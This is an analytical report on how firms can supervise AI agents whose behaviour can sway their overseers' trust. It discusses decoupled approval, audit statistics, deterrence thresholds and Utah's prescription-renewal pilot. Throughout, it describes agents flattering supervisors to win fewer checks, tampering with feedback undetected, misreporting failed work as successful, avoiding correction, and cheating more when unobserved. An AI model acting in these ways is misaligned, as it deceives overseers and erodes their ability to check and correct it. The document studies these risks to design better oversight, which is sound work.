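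Anthropic removed the agent's prose because a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had already approved a deletion, might sway the check. When its engineers put the agent's messages and the tool output back, the check did worse on a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because they restored both at once, the result doesn't show how much harm the prose did by itself, and Anthropic thinks a shorter record may also be easier to read. Removing the user's messages as well made the check block actions that users had plainly asked for.

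The clerk could similarly compare a payment with the invoice and the order, and rate it before opening the agent's report. The rating would then depend on the payment, not on how the agent described it. But the clerk needs the documents, because hiding an explanation doesn't by itself make anyone a better judge. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw no explanation still accepted about half of the wrong answers. The clerk would also miss some good arguments, though the agent could still attach evidence that others wrote, such as a supplier's delivery notes.

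An agent's actions can also impress its supervisor. Like the robot arm that cleared the bottles before the wine glass, an invoice agent could process its easiest payments first, while the clerk is still checking most payments. A clerk who looked only at payments would see a perfect record with no false entries.

### Taking ratings out of the agent's score

Another approach is to remove the agent's reason to influence the signal, without changing the signal itself. By the control-incentive test, an agent has no such reason if trust can't affect its score. Keeping trust ratings out of training is a first step, but the agent would still gain from being trusted if more trust meant fewer checks that lower its score. Ratings can also influence which model a company releases, as they did in the A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o. Such tests would favour a pleasing model even if nobody had trained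 it on ratings.

Developers who train an agent on people's approval can change how they collect it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant trained on its user's answers to regular questions about how satisfied they are. The assistant might learn to make the user a more generous rater. One solution is for the user to rate each action before the assistant takes it, so that the action can't influence its own rating. But the assistant would then have to wait for the user at every step.

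Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same distribution. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, and training uses only that approval.

Suppose the invoice agent writes flattering reports half the time and plain ones otherwise. The clerk would honestly rate a flattering report 5 and a plain one 6, but adds 2 points to any rating made just after receiving flattery. If the clerk rates the report they received, flattering reports score 7 and plain ones 6, so training favours flattery. Under decoupled approval, the clerk receives one report and rates a separately drawn draft. Half the drafts of each kind are rated just after the clerk receives flattery, so each kind gains 1 point on average. Flattering drafts then average 6 and plain ones 7, so training favours plain reports.

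The general proof has the same logic. Let δ(k) be the supervisor's honest approval of the queried action k, c the distortion caused by the action the agent took, and ∇log π(k) the direction of change that makes k more likely. The average training step is then

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)].

The distortion drops out because c is independent of k and the average of ∇log π(k) is zero. That average is zero because probabilities must add up to one, so making one action more likely makes others less likely.

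Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. An agent receives its feedback as the distance between two blocks, so it can raise its observed score by pushing or throwing a block.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
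| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval did as well as it could have, since even agents with nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks did so in 6 percent of episodes. The penalty failed, although its detector had caught every case of tampering by another agent. The agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes. A firm that penalised its agent for detectable flattery could likewise teach it to flatter more subtly.

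The proof requires the distortion to be the same for every action the supervisor might rate. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because some actions are "self-aggrandizing", meaning they raise approval of that same action. If the agent persuaded the clerk that friendly reports are a sign of good service, friendly drafts would gain more approval than plain ones. The researchers suspect the method still works when such actions are rare, and it did work in their 3D world, which doesn't strictly meet the requirement.

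The method also assumes that approval is accurate. A clerk who honestly prefers flattering drafts will reward them however the developers collect the ratings. A clerk will also reward a false report of success if, like the simulated customers with the failed bookings, the clerk can't tell that it's false. Decoupling may even make the clerk's job harder, because the clerk has to judge actions whose results nobody will see.

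### Scoring the agent against an uninfluenced user

Developers could instead replace the real user's response with a prediction. *Agent Incentives* describes a recommender scored on predicted clicks. That recommender still has an incentive to find posts the user would like, because those raise the prediction. To keep the effect of earlier posts out of the prediction, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone.

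For the invoice agent, the predictor would estimate how a clerk who had never dealt with the agent would rate a single report. Flattery that builds goodwill over weeks would then not raise the prediction. But a compliment that pleases a stranger still would, and so would a report that exploits a quirk of the predictor. Meta's reward model, for example, strongly favored a version of the company's chatbot that real users engaged with less.

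An agent scored by someone's present standards may also have a reason to keep those standards from changing. Everitt and colleagues show this in their paper on reward tampering, with a simulated agent that should gather diamonds but starts with instructions that mistakenly reward rocks. If it passes the user, the user corrects the instructions. An agent that judges the future by its current instructions, and foresees that new ones would change its behaviour, avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If the agent instead plans as though its instructions will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user, who corrects it.

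Another option is to score the agent by the standards the user would have had if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless course. This removes the reward for manipulation, but the agent may also ignore a genuine correction. Suppose the clerk becomes stricter after finding that the agent has paid three invoices twice. If the agent had followed the harmless course, it would not have made those mistakes and the clerk would not have become stricter, so the agent could still be scored by the old, laxer standard.

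The original standard may not even protect the user from influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that maximises his original preferences will encourage him to become one, and will keep encouraging him after he becomes a poet and hates it, because his new preferences don't count.

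### Shortening the planning horizon

An agent benefits from flattering a clerk for a month to get fewer checks later only if it is optimised over a month or more. Developers could therefore train the agent to consider only the immediate consequences of each action. This may explain most of the improvement in the apple-gathering experiment, where tampering fell from 78 to 18 percent when agents learned from approval one step at a time, before any decoupling. The agents could still do the task well because the supervisor's approval already accounted for later consequences.

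These short-sighted agents still tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for the blocks. That is less reassuring for an agent whose job is writing reports, because every report gives it a chance to influence the clerk.

According to Carroll and colleagues, a shorter horizon rules out influence that takes more steps than the agent considers. It can also leave too few steps for influence to increase the agent's total reward. In one of their examples, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. The system loses 100 points for the first item, which Bob hates, and gains 100 for each later one, which he likes. It gains from converting him only if it looks at least three steps ahead. The paper also proves that, in a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of preferences, a long enough horizon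 always creates an incentive to change the person if the changed person yields a higher average reward in the long run.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, because an agent with a short horizon ignores the later drawbacks of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead always chooses it, while one with a longer horizon might not. A short-sighted invoice agent has no reason to spend weeks winning over the clerk, but it may report a failed payment as successful if the supplier won't complain until next month.

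Since no horizon is safe in every case, Carroll and colleagues ask what an AI system should maximise if it can change the person it serves. In their model, a person's outlook includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so a supervisor's trust would count as part of it. They compare eight answers:

| What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's outlook at that moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
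| Satisfaction by the person's final outlook | Lets the influenced person approve the influence |
| Satisfaction by the person's original outlook | Can lock it in, or lead the person away from it |
| Satisfaction by the outlook the person would have had without the system | Can still reward influence, and gives up on improving that outlook |
| Satisfaction at each moment, if the person's outlook develops as it would have without the system | Often allows little except doing nothing |
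| Satisfaction at the next step only | Still rewards influence that pays at once, and limits what the system can do |
| Satisfaction by one outlook that the designers consider correct | Designers must choose it, and the system can still lead people away from it |
| Only improvements that every possible version of the person prefers to inaction | May leave nothing but inaction |

All eight either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful in some situations. The paper's toy examples prove that each failure is possible, but not that it is common. The paper also assumes the designers know exactly how people's outlooks would change, which makes the problem easier than it is in reality.

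This problem is smaller for a supervisor's trust than for Bob's politics. There may be no neutral way to decide which version of Bob should judge a recommender, but a firm can count an invoice agent's errors regardless of what the clerk thinks of the agent.

### Comparing trust with trustworthiness

A firm could estimate the agent's trustworthiness separately and act on the difference between that estimate and the clerk's trust. If flattery raised the clerk's trust but not the estimate, the firm could order more checks. The agent would then do better to raise the estimate, so the estimate has to come from evidence that the agent doesn't write.

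Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that makes this comparison as people use it. One score estimates the user's trust, mostly from whether they accept the chatbot's answers and partly from their ratings. Another estimates how trustworthy the chatbot is. When the trust score exceeds the trustworthiness score by more than a set margin, the chatbot warns the user to verify its output. When trust is too low, it encourages them to rely on it. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. A hidden researcher sometimes introduced flaws or prompted the chatbot to correct or explain itself.

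The gap between the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness was easier to detect than to close. The trustworthiness score fell 25 times, and in 16 of those cases the user's trust score didn't change. When the chatbot showed only its warning to users who trusted it too much, their trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. Explanations that added background information raised trust on three of the four occasions when it was already too high. Corrections narrowed the gap all six times, but by raising the chatbot's trustworthiness score, and the user's trust also rose in half of those cases.

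The trustworthiness score was also weaker than an independent estimate should be. Researchers assigned the changes to it by hand, starting from the underlying model's score of 0.925 out of 1 on a general knowledge test. Users' initial trust averaged 0.658, so the system classified all fifteen as trusting it too little before they had asked anything. The invoice agent's firm would face the same problem. If the clerk's trust score on a questionnaire is 0.7 and 95 percent of payments are correct, the firm can't tell from those numbers whether the clerk trusts the agent too little, too much or about the right amount, because they measure different things. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown their two scores to be comparable.

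### Who should adjust the trust?

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) had more success in changing what people do. Each participant answered 30 questions in a row. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors made diagnoses. For each question, they gave an answer, saw an AI assistant's answer, made a final choice, learned which answer was right, and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower.

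In the trust-adaptive versions, the assistant gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. Both kinds of explanation helped. In a test with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, highly trusting people switched to its wrong answers 42 percent of the time, down from 56 percent without the adaptation. People with low trust rejected its right answers 44 percent of the time, down from 65 percent. Showing everyone the same explanations generally worked less well. Making highly trusting people wait ten seconds before their final choice also reduced their reliance on wrong answers.

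The conditions were favourable because participants learned the right answer after every question, which a clerk seldom does. The rule also depended on participants reporting how much they trusted the assistant. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the course of the interaction instead, their best method's estimates correlated only moderately (about 0.5) with what people reported. The rule also responded to the level of trust whether or not the assistant deserved it, so users would be told to doubt even an assistant that is nearly always right and may deserve a 9.

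An agent that adjusts its supervisor's trust needs to know how much the supervisor trusts it and what would change that, and an agent trying to avoid checks would need the same knowledge. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using models of people's trust to manipulate them, and recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. Yet an adjustment meant to help can easily mislead. In one of their own tests, when trust was low, the assistant displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message didn't improve people's decisions, but if it had, they would have been relying on the assistant more because of something untrue.

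In these experiments the assistant never decided whether to raise or lower anyone's trust. The researchers set the thresholds, and in most of the tests they also prepared the explanations in advance and checked them by hand. The results therefore support adjusting to trust only by a fixed rule, not at the agent's discretion. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest training language models to estimate trust and decide when to intervene, but an agent that loses points whenever the clerk checks a payment would have little reason to write a convincing case against its own work.

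The firm could give the job to separate software that the agent can't influence, and hide the clerk's trust score from the agent. That software could get its counterarguments from another model or from the payment records. A forced pause would be simpler because nobody has to write anything.

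## How much verified performance justifies less supervision?

A firm that can compare the clerk's trust with its payment records could also set the monitoring rate from the records alone, so that flattering the clerk would no longer lower the rate. The agent would then earn lighter supervision through verified performance, a record of results checked against evidence that the agent did not write or select.

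At first, the clerk would check every payment against the order, the supplier's delivery note and the bank's record of the transfer. After enough correct payments, the firm would have the clerk check only a random sample, say 5 percent of finished payments, picked by software that the agent can't influence. The agent couldn't steer the audits towards its best work, and the share of faults in the sample would be a fair estimate of the share among all finished payments.

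The firm would need a separate record for each kind of task and each level of possible harm. A thousand correct payments to domestic suppliers are weak evidence about foreign ones, and no evidence that the agent can safely change a supplier's bank details. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to skills and settings. Evidence that an agent analyses problems well doesn't show that it can act alone, and results from an isolated test environment don't automatically carry over to real work.

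A performance record also becomes outdated when the system changes. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs results from the exact system in use, so a firm that changes the model, prompt, tools or workflow should retest whatever the change affects. This is sound but hard to follow for systems that change constantly. Cursor's cycle for updating Composer takes about five hours, which is too short for any version to build much of a record. Such a firm would have to rely more on rerunning a fixed set of past tasks after every change.

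The firm should also restore checks faster than it removes them. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose that an agent should gain autonomy in a skill only with good evidence and a person's approval, but lose it automatically when its work gets worse. One minor fault shouldn't be enough to trigger full checks, though. Suppose the firm tolerates faults in 1 percent of payments and the agent makes them in 0.5 percent. Auditing 5 percent of payments would still find a fault about once in every 4,000 payments, and returning to full checks each time would waste the clerk's effort. It would be better to restore checks when the fault rate exceeds the limit, and to return to full checks immediately only after a serious fault.

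### How many clean checks are enough?

Suppose a share f of the agent's payments contain a fault. The chance that n random checks all find nothing wrong is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for f gives the 95 percent upper bound, the highest fault rate that n clean checks can't rule out at that confidence level. Unless n is small, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Clean checks | 95% upper bound on the fault rate | Working days needed at 10 audits a day |
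|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 |
| 59 | 5% | 6 |
| 300 | 1% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3,000 |

The last column is based on 200 invoices a day, with 5 percent audited. At that volume, it would take about six weeks to show that the fault rate is below 1 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about twelve years, by which time the firm would probably have replaced the agent.

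Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use this bound to criticise the common practice of letting an agent work alone after ten clean approvals. That record can't rule out a failure rate of 26 percent. This figure is different from the chance that the next action fails, which would be about 8 percent if every failure rate had seemed equally likely beforehand.

Each fault the checks find raises the number of checks required. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to test systems trained by reinforcement learning, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence takes 45 tests if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. For the invoice agent, a single fault would raise the number of checks needed from 300 to about 475.

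A firm that keeps testing until the agent passes can also be misled. Taneja and Weber consider a rule that requires 59 clean approvals in a row and restarts the count after every rejection. An agent that fails 5 percent of the time would need 392 approvals on average to pass. They present this as the burden of the rule, but the rule is also flawed because such an agent always passes eventually. Even an agent that fails 10 percent of the time would pass after about 5,000 approvals on average. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a bound that stays valid however often testers look at it and whenever they stop.

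These calculations assume that a check always catches a fault. A clean approval is weak evidence if the clerk has stopped reading, so Weber and Taneja recommend occasional seeded checks to test for this. For example, a firm could plant ten known errors among the payments. If the clerk caught eight, 300 clean checks would support a fault rate below about 1.25 percent instead of 1 percent. If the clerk is careful, good results may partly reflect the clerk's skill, as Taneja and Weber point out, but the firm needs to know how the agent performs without a reviewer. Audits of payments that nobody reviewed beforehand come closer to measuring that.

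Faults take longer to surface after the firm switches to audits. If the clerk audits a random 5 percent of payments and 1 percent of payments are faulty, one payment in 2,000 is both faulty and audited. The clerk therefore finds the first fault after 2,000 payments on average, by which time the agent has made about 20 faulty ones. The chance that the clerk finds none in the first 2,000 payments is 37 percent. The firm might accept twenty overpayments of £50 to save the clerk's time, but it could hardly accept twenty of £50,000, so it should keep checking every payment of that size.

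### What an average hides

Suppose the agent succeeds on 99 percent of easy invoices and 80 percent of hard ones, and 95 percent of invoices are easy. Its overall success rate is 98 percent, but hard invoices account for just over half of its failures. If a new contract raised the share of hard invoices to 30 percent, overall success would fall to about 93 percent even if the agent stayed the same.

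Separate records would reveal this, but they need more checks. Only 10 of the firm's 200 daily invoices are hard, so a 5 percent audit would reach about one hard invoice every two days, and 300 checks would take 600 working days. If the clerk checked every hard invoice, the same 300 checks would take 30 days. The firm would do better to check every hard invoice and audit a sample of the easy ones. If it keeps many records, it should also expect the agent to pass some tests by luck. An agent that fell just short of the standard on 100 kinds of task would still pass the 95 percent test on about five.

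Average accuracy also doesn't show whether an agent fails in ways a firm can anticipate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures of reliability, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of general assistant tasks such as web research, and the part of τ-bench they used simulates airline customer service.

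Consistency depends partly on whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents that are both right 80 percent of the time can therefore score differently. One always succeeds on the same 80 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1. The other succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts at each task, so it scores 0.36. If the tasks are invoices, a firm can learn which ones the consistent agent gets wrong and give them to a clerk. The inconsistent agent might fail on any invoice, including one it handled correctly yesterday.

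Predictability concerns the agent's confidence in its own work. An agent that reports 80 percent confidence in every payment, and gets 80 percent of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which payments to check. To be useful for that, its confidence must be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure this separately as discrimination.

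Robustness is how well performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that caused a catastrophe 1 percent of the time could still have a good average.

They found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when instructions were reworded. Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination generally improved only on τ-bench. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models broke fewer rules, but the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for firms that want agents to pay invoices.

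The study used only one software setup for each benchmark and tested models older than the strongest current ones. It also discarded 24 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them. Wrong answer keys had made some agents look overconfident when they were right. A firm that tests its agent on old invoices should also check that the answers it grades against are correct.

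Differences in predictability can change how much supervision an agent needs. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), mostly at Scale AI, tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8 percent correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5 percent. To reach 76 percent with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6 percent. The researchers chose each review policy on one set of cases and tested it on another, so a policy couldn't pass just by fitting the cases used to choose it. The 76 percent target is low for medical work, but the comparison shows that agents with nearly equal accuracy can need different amounts of human review.

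*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a similar procedure. Experts evaluate a sample of answers from a pilot, and the firm picks the rule that releases the most answers without review while keeping their error rate below a chosen limit, at a specified level of statistical confidence. But if the rule relies on the agent's own stated confidence, the agent again supplies some of the evidence that determines its supervision, and it could avoid checks by sounding surer. Random audits of its most confident answers would guard against that.

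### Prescriptions in Utah

One scheme already links supervision to results. In Utah, a chatbot from Doctronic renews prescriptions under an agreement that exempts it from some state rules for twelve months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) sets out three phases of review. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal afterwards. Then they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

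In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the programme's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce declined, explaining in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the system must show consistent safety in one phase before the next begins, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks. By July, the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). The programme's oversight board had five members, all AI specialists and none of them doctors.

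The scheme rightly uses real cases, keeps some random checks permanently and doesn't let the company decide alone when to move on. But 250 reviews are few. Even if doctors found nothing wrong, the reviews would only support the claim that the fault rate is below about 1.2 percent. The formulary also lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. A good overall result could hide poor decisions about the riskiest medicines. The review plan lists what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass marks.

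Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When they didn't, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered only the cases the first doctor had questioned. When the system declined to renew, doctors agreed 69 percent of the time and otherwise thought it too cautious.

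These doctors work with Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, so the state had not rushed to reduce the checks.

Other schemes remain proposals. *Soei* (2026) describes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended. An agent earns each level separately for each class of task, and loses it automatically if, for example, a model upgrade makes its results worse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that an outside body could issue certificates of autonomy, so that developers would not judge their own agents. Pan and colleagues report that the US National Institute of Standards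 and Technology has drafted a four-stage method for testing AI systems: state the objectives, design tests for the context, take measurements and question the evidence.

### Late results, gamed tests and rare disasters

Many results take months to appear, and some never do. If foreign suppliers can take three months to complain, the firm shouldn't count a foreign payment as correct until three months have passed. By then the firm may have replaced the agent that the record describes, so the record may never justify fewer checks on those payments. Some work, such as a strategy memo, has no result that the firm can check against a bank record. Experts who don't know who wrote the memo could rate it, which would at least remove the influence of a friendly working relationship. Where that isn't practical, the firm should keep reviewing the work.

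The Utah pilot uses doctors' agreement as a substitute for patients' health. In a joint letter to the chair of the licensing board, the American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone don't establish safety, and that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. Patients could miss those check-ups even if a system made the right decision on every renewal. The state plans to take most of its outcome measures in later phases, after it has loosened the review.

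An agent can also improve its score without doing better work. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise for reliability scores and leave the underlying faults in place. Random audits of real work are harder to game than a fixed test because they check the payments the firm cares about. But an agent can still exploit what the measure leaves out, as Composer did when it learned to avoid risky edits. The invoice agent could improve its record by handing every difficult invoice back to the clerk, so the firm should count those too. Even an audited record is misleading if the agent behaves well only until checks are reduced.

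Rare disasters are the hardest problem for this approach, because a clean record is poor evidence about events that might happen once in 100,000 tasks. Li and colleagues studied the related question of how much testing it takes before a new type of failure becomes unlikely. They sorted the failures in SWE-chat, the collection of coding sessions, into 538 types. On average, they had to check 3,045 sessions to establish with 95 percent confidence that the next session had less than a 10 percent chance of containing a new type of failure. When a cheap automated judge handled most of the sessions, only 896 needed a full check, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943.

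That much work yields only a loose limit on how often new failures appear, and no limit on how much damage they do. For the worst outcomes, a firm should restrict what the agent can do instead of waiting for a good record. It could cap the agent's daily payments and have a person phone the supplier before any change of bank details. Taneja and Weber, whose company makes software that controls agents' actions, sort actions into 33 classes and never let an agent perform 13 of them unattended, whatever its record. Those 13 include deleting repositories and changing access rights. Such restrictions are less convenient, but they don't depend on estimating a tiny probability from too little data.

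### What should happen to the clerk's opinion?

A firm that ignored its clerks' opinions would lose useful information. A clerk may notice that the agent writes rudely to suppliers, or that several correct payments went to companies with the same address. Checking payments against orders would reveal neither. Similarly, before the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, although the formal tests looked good.

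To use these observations without rewarding flattery, the firm can let them raise the monitoring rate but never lower it. The verified record would set the minimum rate. A complaint or a sharp fall in ratings would add checks, preferably on the payments that worried the clerk, and high ratings would change nothing. The firm should record how many payments each clerk handled because, as Pan and colleagues note, a count of incidents isn't a rate. Three complaints in a month would be alarming after 50 payments but unremarkable after 5,000.

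Utah's agreement partly follows this pattern. Doctronic has to report complaints to the state throughout the pilot, but it measures patients' satisfaction only in the third phase, so a high score can't help it reach that phase. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, since patients who find the service confusing or slow may stop using it. A firm can likewise use ratings to decide how the agent's reports should look or which tasks the clerks want it to take on.

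The agent would still have some reason to please the clerk, because a happy clerk complains less. But flattery could only prevent the extra checks that complaints trigger, and the random audits would continue. An honest agent that keeps correcting the clerk might draw more complaints, since people trusted Naveed and Fain's objective persona less than the ordinary assistant. The extra checks would take some of the clerk's time, but if the agent's corrections were right, the checks would also add clean results to its record.

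## What happens when the agent knows that a good record means fewer checks?

Suppose the invoice agent has earned lighter supervision honestly. The clerk checked 300 payments against the orders and found nothing wrong, so the firm now audits 5 percent of payments. The record is accurate, but it describes how the agent behaved while the clerk checked every payment, and most payments now go unchecked.

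Some faults, such as misreading smudged invoices, don't depend on how often the agent is checked. But if the agent behaves differently when checks are rarer, its record under full checks is a poor predictor of how it will behave once checks are reduced.

At least one recent model behaves differently when it expects a review. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 sixty coding tasks whose tests no correct program could pass, so the model could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 22. When it was told in an added sentence that an AI reviewer would read the whole session, it cheated on 8 of the same tasks. However, a plain instruction not to cheat in this way, with no mention of a reviewer, cut the number to 1. The notice of review may therefore have worked partly by making clear what the user wanted.

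Random audits solve part of the problem, because they sample the agent's conduct after checks have been reduced. The firm should therefore start a new record each time it reduces checks. It also has to decide how low the rate of checks can go before careless work benefits the agent.

### The rate at which shortcuts stop paying

Suppose the agent can save effort by paying an invoice without comparing it with the order. If nobody checks the payment, this shortcut gains the agent g units on its developers' measure. If a check exposes the shortcut, the agent loses L units. At a monitoring rate of m, the average result of a shortcut is

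(1 − m)g − mL.

This is negative when m is above g/(g + L), and checks then deter the shortcut. With g = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 10 percent.

| Monitoring rate | Average result of a shortcut for the agent |
|---|---|
| 20% | −1.0 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 5% | +0.5 |
| 1% | +0.9 |

Auditing 5 percent of invoices could therefore give the firm a fair estimate of the fault rate but be too little to deter shortcuts. If the clerk noticed only eight in ten of the shortcuts they checked, the threshold would rise to 12.5 percent. On invoices where a shortcut saves 3 units instead of 1, it would be 25 percent even if the clerk noticed every shortcut they checked.

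A trust rule can easily push the monitoring rate below the threshold. If the rate is one minus the trust signal, shortcuts become worthwhile for the agent once the signal passes 0.9, whether the agent raised it by good work or by flattery. This is a reason to set a minimum rate of random audits that neither trust nor a good record can lower. The firm can only estimate g and L, so it should set the minimum somewhat above the calculated threshold. With a 15 percent minimum, the clerk would check at least 30 of the 200 daily payments.

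A minimum level of auditing also helps when an agent's own reports determine where auditors look. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) simulated models that report which factors influenced their answers. When audits depended on the report, leaving factors out was the best choice in 26 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the scoring method. With a 10 percent floor of audits that did not depend on the report, reporting truthfully was the best choice in 98.4 percent of cases.

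The minimum rate of checks has to be fixed because a supervisor who decides each day whether to check will be tempted to drop it. Suppose a check costs the firm £2 and prevents a £40 loss if the agent has taken a shortcut. When the agent never takes shortcuts, every check wastes £2, so the clerk has a reason to stop. Once the clerk stops, the agent gains by taking shortcuts. In the standard inspection game, neither side gains by changing its behaviour when the clerk checks 10 percent of payments and the agent takes shortcuts on 5 percent (£2 divided by £40). A heavier penalty would lead to fewer checks and leave the number of shortcuts unchanged. If the firm instead commits to checking slightly more than 10 percent, the agent has no reason to take shortcuts.

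### A robot with two plans

*To Monitor Or Not*, the 2019 paper on robots that change plans when unobserved, calculates such a threshold for a robot that delivers coffee and a parcel. The robot can make two trips, which every supervisor would accept. It can also carry both items on one tray, which is quicker, but some supervisors would stop it because the coffee might spill. The robot doesn't know which kind of supervisor it has. The paper assumes that the robot isn't malicious and that it never shows the supervisor one plan while carrying out another. The supervisor can read the plan beforehand, watch the robot work, or do neither.

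If the supervisor objects to the single tray, no pair of fixed choices is stable. The robot makes two trips when it is always watched, which makes the watching seem unnecessary, but it would use the single tray if the watching stopped. The paper therefore calculates a "trust boundary", the least checking that still makes two trips the robot's better option. Two trips cost the robot 17.8 units. The single tray costs it 13.5 if nobody watches and 26.5 if the supervisor steps in. Using the single tray therefore saves the robot about 4.3 units when nobody watches and adds about 8.7 when the supervisor steps in, which puts the threshold at 33 percent, or roughly 20 minutes of watching per hour.

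In a small study, 32 engineering students divided an hour between watching the robot and paid exam marking. They knew the payoffs and had five attempts. At first, 5 students chose nearly the best division, 18 watched more than necessary, and 9 watched too little and earned less because the robot took the risky plan. Most moved towards the threshold with practice, but 15 students with high average scores kept varying their strategy and sometimes watched so little that they took a large loss. A firm that looked for its threshold by trial and error would probably cross it too, and lose money on real invoices.

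### What can a trained model lose?

An employee caught cutting corners may lose a bonus or a job. A language model has neither, so L has to be some other loss. If a discovered shortcut doesn't lower anything that the agent's training or planning takes into account, L is zero and the threshold is 100 percent, which means deterrence would require checking everything.

One possible loss is the return of full checks. In the earlier flattery example, the agent lost 3 units per check. If checks rose from 5 percent of payments back to all of them, it would lose another 855 units over 300 payments, far more than it gains from a shortcut. But this deters only an agent that plans hundreds of payments ahead. Developers can shorten an agent's planning horizon to weaken its incentive to seek trust, but this also weakens the deterrent.

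The loss is most concrete during training, when it can be a lower reward. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models against a flawed automated scorer and audited some of the responses. An audited response instead received a score from two better reward models, minus a penalty if the flawed scorer had overrated it by too much. Rarer audits carried heavier penalties, so that the expected penalty stayed the same. Raising the audit rate from 2 to 20 percent increased the share of comparisons that the model's responses won by about 4 percentage points, while rare, severe audits barely beat no audits. A classic economic theory of crime predicts that frequent and rare audits would deter equally when the expected penalty is the same.

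Frequent audits may also have helped because each one replaced a flawed score with a better one, so the models could have been learning what good work looks like as well as avoiding penalties. Either way, a developer who audits one response in fifty can't count on a huge penalty to make up for auditing so rarely.

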